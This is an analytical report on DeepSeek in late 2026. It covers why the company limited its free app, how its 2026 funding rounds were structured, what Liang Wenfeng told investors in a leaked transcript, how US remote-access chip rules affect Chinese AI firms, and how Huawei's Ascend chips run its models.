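DeepSeek may have had other reasons not to offer a subscription. Selling one would have meant promising service just after two months of failures. 差评 predicted that if DeepSeek had to limit subscribers too, they would complain that it took their money and still cut them off. DeepSeek would also need billing, customer support and refunds for a product that, according to 冀, was never a commercial priority.

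Charging by use would avoid the problem of heavy users, and DeepSeek already offers that through the API and Chat Demo. But the app lacks a payment button for people who don't know what an API key is.

### Advertising, higher prices and queues

Advertising could bring in money without charging users. To match API prices, ads would have to earn up to 20 yuan for every thousand exchanges like the one 潮新闻 tested, which is not unusual for online advertising. But ads wouldn't ease the shortage, and they would give the company a reason to keep people in the app longer, which uses more computing power.

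Higher API prices would ease the shortage directly, because some paying customers would send fewer requests. DeepSeek raised prices in August but partly reversed the increase in September, nine weeks before the limits. The lower prices probably encouraged more use, so DeepSeek may have contributed to its own shortage. Its reasoning about costs was sound, since each request did take less computing, but total demand could still grow enough to outweigh the savings.

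A new price rise would send some customers to other hosts of V4.1 Flash, a few of which charge much less than DeepSeek. That would ease the load on DeepSeek's chips, but the company would lose the revenue and perhaps the customers for good. A price rise would also fit poorly with the aim DeepSeek stated when it released DeepInfer, which was to bring AI to more people at a lower price (刘, 2026, *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*).

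DeepSeek could also have made free users wait in a queue, which works well for short peaks. If the servers can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive, 600 people are waiting after an hour, and the last of them waits six minutes. The queue shrinks once fewer than 100 requests a minute arrive, but if demand stays at 110 all day, it keeps growing until people give up.

Paying customers have limits too. In early September, DeepSeek allowed an API customer up to 2,500 simultaneous requests to V4 Flash. Such a limit protects the servers from overload by any one customer but does little when the number of customers grows.

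Of these options, a queue for the first message in an old conversation would have suited the problem best. The novelist could have waited until 2 a.m. for the model to reprocess the book, then continued from the new cache. DeepSeek has not said whether it considered this.

### What DeepSeek could lose

The limits could damage DeepSeek's reputation. 差评 notes that the company doesn't usually pay for advertising and relies mainly on what people say about its models to attract users.

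DeepSeek also loses information by limiting free use. Free users ask about things that programming agents never handle, such as a medical bill or the plot of a novel, and their complaints and corrections can show where a model fails. The people most affected by the limits had the longest conversations, which help show whether a model still follows an instruction from three weeks earlier. API traffic can replace some of this information, but most API requests come from programs and don't include complaints.

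Larger rivals such as Doubao and Qwen were well placed to take the users who left. During a shortage, each user who switches frees some of DeepSeek's computing power and adds to a competitor's load. DeepSeek loses business later if, for example, a student who moved to Doubao in November starts a company and builds it on ByteDance's models because they are familiar.

The damage may be limited, since the change hardly affected light users. 智东西 found that some users defended the company, saying it had never designed the app for role-play or companionship. But people who use the app for work also lost conversations without warning.

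冀 criticised DeepSeek for this lack of openness and argued that a product with so many users needs clearer rules. Publishing the rules would have used almost no computing power. Someone who knows that a conversation closes after seven days can export it in time, or send a short message on the sixth day, while the model can still use the cache.

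## Who funded DeepSeek in 2026, and on what terms?

DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, roughly a third of it in a round that closed in June and the rest in October. The largest sums came from Liang Wenfeng, Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Liang kept control because almost none of the other investors received a vote.

### Why DeepSeek took outside money

Until 2026, Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for all of DeepSeek's work (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). The models Liang wanted to train next needed far more chips. According to extracts from a leaked transcript in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he told investors in May that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips, presumably the Hopper generation. He said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would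 take 50,000 of the much newer GB300, not counting chips for research.

Liang also worried about losing staff. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a summary of the transcript on the portal ifeng, quotes him as saying that a stable team was the one thing he could not give up. He added that the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving. He may have meant that DeepSeek could now pay more, or that a price set by outside investors made employees' shares worth keeping.

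DeepSeek also seems to have been spending more than it earned. Liang said in May that its cash flow could turn positive at about $1 billion of revenue a year. By September its sales had reached that annual rate, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), so it probably needed the second, larger round more to expand than to cover losses.

### The first round

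The June round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and valued DeepSeek at over $50 billion, Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, Tencent 10 billion, and CATL and an affiliated fund 5 billion. 界面新闻 lists six smaller investments: 3 billion yuan each from the internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG, and 1.5 billion each from the firms Loyal Valley and Shixiang.

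The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, added just under 1 billion yuan. These amounts add up to the 51 billion yuan total that 郑 (2026) gives in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, so the list is probably complete.

The exact valuation is less certain. 界面新闻 put it at just over $50 billion, or about 338 billion yuan, including the new money. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who put it at about 400 billion yuan. On those figures, investors in the round bought between 13% and 15% of the company.

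Liang contributed 20 billion, or 39% of the round. Jiang described this as nearly half, and Dina called it a controlling share, but it would not give Liang control by itself. It did keep outsiders' holdings small. They got about 8% or 9% of the company, instead of the 13% to 15% they would have received if they had funded the whole round.

### Investment without votes

Most of the investors put their money into a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which holds DeepSeek shares for them. In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions, while the limited partners supply the money and share in any gains. Liang manages Hangzhou Chengli, so he decides how to vote its shares.

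If Tencent wanted DeepSeek to introduce a paid membership for its app, Tencent's managers could suggest it to Liang. He might listen, since Tencent is also a large user of DeepSeek's models, but if he refused, Tencent would have no vote to use against him.

In the first round, only the state AI fund invested outside the partnership that left the other investors without votes. Its stake of less than 0.3% was too small to affect a vote, but a direct shareholder may have better access to company information than a limited partner.

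The first-round investors also reportedly accepted a five-year lock-up, during which they cannot sell. If it began when the round closed, it will last until June 2031.

Many smaller investors are one more step removed from DeepSeek. Korrun, a Chinese luggage maker, put 40 million yuan into a 2.9 billion yuan Monolith fund. The fund put all its money into Hangzhou Chengli, which invested it in DeepSeek. Korrun therefore has a small financial interest in DeepSeek through two partnerships, but no say in DeepSeek or Hangzhou Chengli.

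### When did Liang speak, and is the transcript genuine?

Most of what outsiders know about Liang's plans comes from a 42-page transcript of a closed-door meeting with investors, which began to spread widely on Chinese social media on the night of 22 July. Some newspapers treated the meeting as recent. 郑 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, placed it during the second funding round, which began in July.

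The meeting took place on 20 May. 姚 (2026) found, in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, that the file gives that date for the recording and 16 July for the transcript. Reports from before the leak also point to May. Bloomberg reported on 22 May that Liang had reaffirmed his commitment to open models and artificial general intelligence (AGI) in at least one meeting with investors. Jiang's article of 18 June mentions an online investor meeting the month before. 冀 writes that Liang told investors in July about the shortage of computing power, but this probably refers to the May meeting.

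There is good evidence that the transcript is broadly genuine. In *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 李 and 温 (2026) checked it with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek, and the investor confirmed the month and the content. But DeepSeek has not confirmed it, as Feng (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, and 姚 could not find the original audio.

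The transcript's general content is more reliable than its exact wording. Software turned the recording into text, and an AI model then tidied it up. The transcript does not mark who is speaking, and it includes a note about possible errors in names and numbers. One extract has Liang discussing the price of "V3.2 Flash", which is probably a mistake for V4 Flash. His general views match what reporters had heard before the leak, but a figure such as the 20,000 chips could be a transcription error.

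### What Liang told investors

Liang said that DeepSeek had one aim, AGI, and that its products were by-products of that work. He described progress towards AGI as a staircase. The step in 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the step in 2026 was agents. The next would be continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its initial training.

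He explained the need for this by comparing a model with a new employee. After two months in an office, an employee who is asked to fetch Xiao Wang knows who that is. Each time a model starts a task, it has to be told who Wang is, what job Wang does, where Wang sits and everything else about the office. Liang therefore thought agents could not yet replace employees. He expected that once models could keep learning, they would help develop their own successors, and that useful household robots would come after that.

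He did not want to spend resources on work that he thought would not make models more intelligent, such as video generation. He also had little interest in competing for users of the free app. He said DeepSeek had tried to serve them well but at one point had not even wanted to keep them, and they stayed anyway. He made these remarks six months before the limits, so they do not explain the decision, but they show that free chat was a low priority for him when chips were scarce.

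Computing power was a much higher priority. Liang believed larger models would work better and said only a lack of chips stopped DeepSeek from building them. He thought Chinese researchers were about as good as American ones but had fewer chances to experiment because they had fewer chips. Estimates in the extracts of how far DeepSeek was behind the United States range from six months to two years. It is unclear whether he was comparing different things or the transcript is muddled.

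Liang wanted to buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price, ideally spending the new money within half a year. He said turning it into Nvidia chips was better than leaving it in the bank. He also expected Chinese chips to prove themselves within a year and saw production as the main obstacle. The leak was still politically awkward, because the founder of China's best-known AI company was telling investors that he wanted to spend their money on American chips.

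He also said that demand hardly depended on price at DeepSeek's prices, and that doubling them would make little difference to how many tokens customers used. In September he told investors that higher prices had not driven customers away, according to a report by the news site The Information, cited by China Daily. If he was right, raising API prices in November would have brought in more money without freeing many chips.

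### The July pause

DeepSeek began talks on a second funding round within weeks of closing the first. A source told Jiang (2026, *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round*) that the company had let only a few selected backers into the June round and that other investors still wanted to invest. In July, DeepSeek planned to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new investment.

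After the transcript spread, Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had told some prospective investors, by phone or in person, that they would not be signing in the next few days as expected. The report, carried by Fortune as *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026), attributes the pause partly to Liang's frustration that his comments had become public. Bloomberg's sources said the company might resume the deal later. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* that Liang informed the investors himself, a detail not in Bloomberg's account.

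A DeepSeek insider told 新浪科技, the technology desk of the portal Sina, the next day that similar rumours were "not credible" and that most outside information was false or guesswork. The company made no official statement.

Bloomberg's account is more convincing. It relied on several people who knew about the talks, while the insider was answering a broader rumour that Liang had also put the stock market listing on hold. Investors who had expected to sign in July did not complete the deal until October. It is hard to say how much of that delay the leak caused, because DeepSeek also greatly increased the size of the round.

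### The second round

By late October DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. The Information first reported the details on 30 October in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and 智东西 summarised them in Chinese the same day. The reported valuation was 615.5 billion yuan including the new money, or 510 billion without it. That was at least a quarter more than in June.

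Company-registration records made public in November list the investors and their shares of the round. DeepSeek used a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, with 31 new partners. Liang owns 99% of the company that serves as its general partner, so he again controls the votes. 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) gives exact percentages for most of the partners.

The records do not give the amounts invested, but they can be estimated. Tencent's subsidiary holds 9.5653% of the partnership, and three funds linked to CATL together hold the same share. Tencent and CATL each reportedly invested 10 billion yuan, which implies a total of about 104.5 billion for the partnership. At that total, the other investors' percentages convert to nearly round sums. Monolith's share comes to about 7.5 billion yuan and Boyu Capital's to about 3.5 billion, matching what The Information had reported.

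| Investor | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | – |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and affiliates | 5 | 10 |
| China Mobile | – | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | – | 8 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
| Fund linked to China Life | – | 5 |
| IDG | 3 | 3.5 |
| Loyal Valley | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Shixiang | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com | 3 | – |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| Others | – | 43 |
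| Total | 51 | 105.5 |

*Billions of yuan, rounded. Most second-round amounts are estimates from the registered percentages.*

The partnership's 104.5 billion is about 1 billion short of the reported total. The national AI fund reportedly invested 1 billion but is not among the 31 partners, so it probably bought its shares directly again. Not every state investor was allowed to do this. 科创板日报 heard of one that stayed out of the round because it would not join the partnership.

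The reported valuation fits the records slightly less well, but the difference is under 2%. Hangzhou Chengyan holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. If 104.5 billion yuan bought that share, the company was worth about 605 billion, or 10 billion less than reported. The rise in DeepSeek's registered capital, a nominal sum used to count ownership, implies the same gap. It rose by 21.1%. An investment of 105.5 billion yuan would produce that rise if the company had been worth 500 billion beforehand, but a rise of only 20.7% if it had been worth 510 billion. The reported valuation may include shares set aside for employees that are not yet in the register.

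Tencent has now put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek and owns a little under 4% of it, without a vote in either partnership.

### State investors and chipmakers

State investors supplied about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first. According to the records, China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Telecom, the national AI fund and the funds linked to China Life and the investment bank CICC together put in about 27 billion yuan. A fund linked to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, put in about 1.7 billion. The 27% figure counts SMIC's fund as state money. Without it, the share is nearer 26%.

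In May, Liang told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent. Five months later, companies and funds tied to the state invested almost 29 billion yuan. This doesn't contradict what he said, because he was explaining why DeepSeek had to support itself, and these investors expect a return. The state now has a larger financial interest in DeepSeek but hardly any more votes, because almost all of the new state money went through Liang's partnership. The government can also influence Chinese AI companies in other ways, such as through licences and rules on which chips they may buy.

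The Information named the memory-chip maker CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors, but CXMT does not appear in the records. They may have invested indirectly. Zhu also founded GigaDevice, another chip company, which invested about 1.5 billion yuan. A fund of Shixi Capital, an investment firm with ties to GigaDevice, invested about 3.5 billion yuan, some of which could have come from CXMT or Zhu.

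### Why did DeepSeek double its target?

DeepSeek raised its fundraising target from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion and finally to 105.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Daily, citing Bloomberg, also reports an intermediate target of 80 billion. All these targets are far above the 10 billion minimum that DeepSeek had in mind in July.

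The Information gave two reasons for the doubling. High-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive, so the same plans needed more money. DeepSeek also wanted protection in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. If investors lose confidence in AI, a company that has already raised money can keep training models while others cut back, and it will have sold its shares at a high price.

Yicai Global attributed the increases to overwhelming investor demand, which explains how DeepSeek could raise so much. The Information gave the company's reasons for wanting to.

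DeepSeek's terms reflected that strong demand. A person familiar with the deal told 科创板日报 that some investors asked for better conditions and were told there was almost no room for negotiation. DeepSeek also vetted investors, gave them little information about the company, and turned down a backer that several fund managers wanted to bring in. Firms from the first round had priority, which helps explain why Monolith, IDG, Loyal Valley and Shixiang all invested again.

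Several internet companies in the round mainly wanted business partnerships with DeepSeek, and others saw the investment as support for Chinese AI. Investors who cared only about returns were more cautious, and some decided to wait after working out the taxes and other costs. Having no vote matters less to an investor who wants access to DeepSeek's technology than to one who may need to change how the company makes money.

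### Plans for a stock market listing

DeepSeek is preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. In July, reports said it might file an application by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. In November a source confirmed to the newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing. The reports of 19 November do not mention a filing.

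CITIC Securities is also an investor. It paid 8 billion yuan for about 1.3% of DeepSeek, so it stands to gain from a high share price as well as from its fees.

A listing would give DeepSeek another way to raise money for chips. It would also require the company to publish accounts, which could show its API revenue and its spending on computing. Outsiders might then learn how much free chat costs the company, which they could only estimate in November.

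### Why the October money came too late for November

On 22 October, the second round was still expected to close within days, and users encountered the new limits on 15 November. DeepSeek had the money for about three weeks at most before it ran short of computing capacity. That was too little time to order chips, install them in a building with enough power and cooling, and test them. In May, Liang ideally wanted to spend the first round's money within six months. At that pace, DeepSeek would finish spending the October money in late April 2027.

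The June money could have helped more, because DeepSeek had had it for five months by November. Some of it may have paid for chips that were running by then, and without those chips the limits would have come sooner or been stricter. But DeepSeek was reportedly putting the money into its data centre in Ulanqab, which very probably was not yet serving users.

The quickest way to add capacity is to rent GPUs that are already running. At $6 an hour each, the top of the range given earlier, 1,000 GPUs would cost about $4.4 million a month, which DeepSeek could have afforded before the second round closed. But many suitable chips were probably already in use, since Tencent and other large companies were also buying up computing power. DeepSeek also may not have wanted to process users' conversations on other companies' machines. Either reason, rather than a lack of money, would explain why it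 did not add GPUs in November.

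## What computing power do US rules deny to Chinese AI companies?

A Chinese AI company can use advanced American chips by buying them or by renting time on them in a data centre abroad. The United States has restricted sales since October 2022, and by mid-November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping even the older chips it had licences to sell to China. Renting needed no licence until 19 November 2026, when a new US rule began to restrict large-scale rental to companies headquartered in China.

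For many purposes, renting GPUs is as good as buying them. A company in Hangzhou that rents 1,000 GPUs in Malaysia can use them over the internet and get results almost as quickly as from GPUs in its own building. It pays by the hour and doesn't have to import any chips.

### Sales to China since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, released its first broad limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 BIS tightened the rules to cover those versions. BIS said both sets of rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own.

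In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, on terms that depended on how far Washington trusted each country. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies could therefore keep shipping advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore without a licence.

Washington then relaxed its policy towards China itself. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the best chip in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which the faster Blackwell generation had already replaced. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that from January 2026 BIS reviewed H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions. The chips had to pass through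 the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If an H200 costs about $30,000, that is about 80,000 chips. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

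### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government also kept H200s out. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, after Chinese officials began approving imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

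ServerNews, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is thirty times the computing power DeepSeek had, by the figure Liang Wenfeng reportedly gave in May. Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, but Beijing held them back, probably to protect demand for Chinese-made chips.

The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since $2.4 billion would buy that many only at $4,000 each. Nvidia may have sold many of them in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or the estimate may be too high. Even 60,000 chips would be a large stock for companies that say they are short of them.

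### Why renting used to be legal

US export law traditionally covered things that cross a border, such as chips or copies of a program. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing cloud computing was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company remote access to chips that required a licence to ship to China.

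Chinese companies made heavy use of this. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), said Chinese internet companies had spent two years building data centres in Southeast Asia, partly to serve online shopping there and partly to get round the export ban. In 2026 Thailand approved ByteDance's $24.8 billion project for its video app TikTok.

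### The rule of 16 November

BIS released the new rule on Monday 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent out computing power, but does not ban the rental itself. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on within or between foreign countries, needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a Chinese company. BIS will decide on each application individually.

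A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rules cover a Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company. The same restriction applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

The restricted hardware includes Nvidia's H200 and its newer data-centre GPUs, along with servers that contain them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the rules still apply when an American chip is built into a foreign-made server.

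BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, or roughly 330 of the faster Blackwell B200s. DeepSeek needed up to 2,200 GPUs to serve its app, website and API in early 2025, about three times the H200 threshold.

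The two law firms describe the threshold slightly differently. Wiley applies it to the computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster applies it to the total supplied to Chinese "companies". A data centre that rents 400 H200s to each of two Chinese customers would be under the threshold by Wiley's description but over it by Morrison Foerster's.

Data centres count together if they share work and data over a network as a single system. A company could still rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training a large model, because the GPUs have to exchange results constantly. It would suit inference better, since each site can answer a question without the others. But if the company balanced its traffic between the sites, BIS might treat them as linked.

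The rules make an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. This helps companies like ByteDance and Alibaba but not DeepSeek, which runs neither a feed nor a shop.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chips, probably because BIS has less control over chips that a foreign company already owns and does not move.

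A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. American companies that build data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also made it harder for some foreign chip designers, depending on their location or ownership, to have advanced processors made abroad.

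To enforce these restrictions, BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. A company that helps others evade the rule could lose access to American technology, and a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip licensing.

Nvidia reacted within days by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). An industry insider told Yicai Global that the suspension was temporary.

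| Way of using Nvidia chips | US rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying H200s for use in China | Licence, case by case | Nvidia not shipping; Beijing had approved few imports |
| Buying newer chips for use in China | Barred | No licensed sales |
| Renting abroad, above the threshold | Data centre needs a licence, case by case | Existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 |
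| Renting abroad, below the threshold | No licence for the rental | Legal, but new chips for the five named countries usually need a licence |

### Could the rule have caused DeepSeek's limits?

The rule came too late to have caused the limits. Users first reported them on the afternoon of Sunday 15 November, China time, which was the early hours of Sunday in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated that Sunday, but news reports put the announcement on Monday. By then the limits were trending on Weibo. No data centre had to change anything until Thursday, and existing suppliers had three more months.

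DeepSeek could in principle have limited free use because it expected the rule. Chinese companies were worried about new restrictions by 12 November, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), another Reuters report. But they responded by trying to rent more chips. A large cloud provider discussed reserving chips overseas, and smaller AI labs considered approaching suppliers in Southeast Asia. The report does not name DeepSeek. This rush could have made rented GPUs scarcer, but DeepSeek's service had been failing more often since early October, and its website already contained code for quotas by 13 November.

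The rule came the week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned because of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to that scandal. Huang was back in his job by 1 December, when members of Congress questioned him for about 12 hours.

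It is uncertain whether DeepSeek rents chips abroad. The best clue is that its serving software, DeepInfer, supports Nvidia's SM100 (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). SM100 is the design of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs, but all the licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported were of the older Hopper generation. DeepSeek gave its figure of $38 per GPU-hour when it first released the software, which suggests that it was running Blackwell chips itself.

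If so, DeepSeek may have rented the chips abroad, which would have needed no licence at the time. The software does not show where the chips are or who owns them, so it is not evidence of smuggling. But if the cluster of roughly 2,000 GPUs estimated earlier consists of rented Blackwell chips, it is about six times over the new threshold, and DeepSeek could lose access to it in 2027.

The older limits on sales are a much more likely cause of the shortage than Nvidia's halt in H200 shipments. They predate DeepSeek and have always restricted what it can buy, and Liang was already complaining of a lack of chips in May. The halt may have made matters worse for the Chinese companies that were receiving H200s, but there is no sign that DeepSeek was one of them. Companies can also keep using the chips they already have, so a halt would slow growth in their capacity, not suddenly reduce it.

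### Smuggled chips and their price

Some chips reach China without a licence. In October 2026 a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records described in an AsiaOne report.

In the largest known case, US prosecutors in March charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert the company's servers, which contained Nvidia chips, to China. The prosecutors said a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers between 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went to China. No court has convicted the defendants. If the charges are true, the Southeast Asian company's purchases over two years were worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the best-documented quarter of 2026.

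Megaspeed denies that it illegally diverted chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 and that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went through the city to Malaysia. Because Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies, it can be hard to tell from outside whether a server in Malaysia is there for rental or on its way to China.

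There is less evidence on prices inside China. Two of Reuters' sources said traders had begun to stockpile restricted Nvidia chips in November because they expected a crackdown on smuggling. Stockpiling normally raises prices, though the sources gave no figures. Their account is consistent with The Information's report that high-end Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive.

A company with customers waiting can afford to pay far more than the normal price for a GPU. If a Blackwell GPU normally cost $50,000 and a smuggler charged double, it would bring in $100,000 in under four months of continuous work at DeepSeek's theoretical revenue of $38 an hour. Real revenue is lower, and there are other costs. Even so, a high price alone would probably not keep DeepSeek from buying, though a lack of sellers or the legal risk might.

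### Arguments for and against the rule

The case for the rule is that a chip in Malaysia can train a Chinese model as well as a chip in China. BIS argues that such models could help a rival develop weapons and carry out cyber-espionage, and that the new control is a logical extension of the old ones. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, had made the same point about remote access when he introduced a bill to restrict it. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate has not yet voted.

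John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step towards protecting America's lead in AI. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips were not for sale to China. This was true of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the company had just sold China $2.4 billion worth of the previous generation.

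Liang's complaint to investors about the lack of chips is some of the best evidence that such limits work as their supporters intend.

Huang has long argued against giving up the Chinese market, and in April he called doing so a disservice to the United States. The usual reasoning is that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Chinese chipmakers, which will use the money to catch up. Liu Dingding, a Chinese industry analyst, told the state-run newspaper Global Times in December that the restrictions were already making many companies rethink how they run their models.

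This argument is weaker for chip sales, because Beijing was holding back H200s in Hong Kong that Washington had agreed to sell, so Chinese chipmakers would have had a protected market anyway. It is stronger for rental, because Chinese companies were renting large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad until the United States intervened. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese companies would build data centres at home with Chinese servers in 2027, even if this was slower and less profitable, because none of the big internet companies dared to fall behind.

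The US rules also cause some economic harm in Southeast Asia. A second insider doubted that, without Chinese customers, the region could use all the computing power it was building. Lenders had already delayed a loan extension for one company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients.

The law firm Morrison Foerster raises a different objection, calling some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". For years companies could rely on BIS's published view that renting out computing power was not an export, and a data centre that relied on that view may object to being treated as a past offender.

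China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the rule on 17 November. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a spokesperson said the United States was stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry had made similar complaints in June, when BIS closed other "loopholes". This time it also threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted.

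## How well do Huawei's chips run DeepSeek's models?

One Ascend 950DT card does a little over a third as much work as a leading rival card, probably one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. This comparison is based on figures DeepSeek published on 1 December 2026, from two hours of real traffic to V4.1 Flash. The figures show that Huawei's chips can serve users quickly, but DeepSeek did not give the prices needed to tell whether they do so cheaply. Training a large model on Ascend is harder than serving one, and so far DeepSeek is only reported to be planning it.

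### Why changing chips is hard

Developers wrote most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. A model's weights are numbers that would work on any chip, but the kernels are harder to move to another chip. Kernels are short programs that carry out basic operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and a fast kernel suits one type of chip. It splits the numbers into blocks that just fit the chip's small internal memory, and fetches the next block while the chip is still calculating with the current one.

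Huawei's chips also divide the work differently. The Ascend 950 has Cube cores, which multiply tables of numbers, and Vector cores, which do most of the rest, such as rescaling and rounding. Each kind runs its own code, so a programmer has to split an operation between them and keep both busy. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN.

A powerful chip can be almost useless if its kernels are poor. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tested V4 Pro on the MI355X, a chip from the American company AMD, when the model came out in April. The model wrote one or two tokens per second for each user, which is slower than most people read. Within 26 days AMD's engineers had increased the chip's output more than 100-fold, almost entirely by replacing general-purpose code with proper kernels.

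Mistakes in kernels can also go unnoticed. One of Nvidia's own programs for running models could handle only lists of 4,096 numbers at a key step, while V4 Pro uses lists of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that stopped the program from starting. It then ran V4 Pro for over a week without crashing, but its output was invalid.

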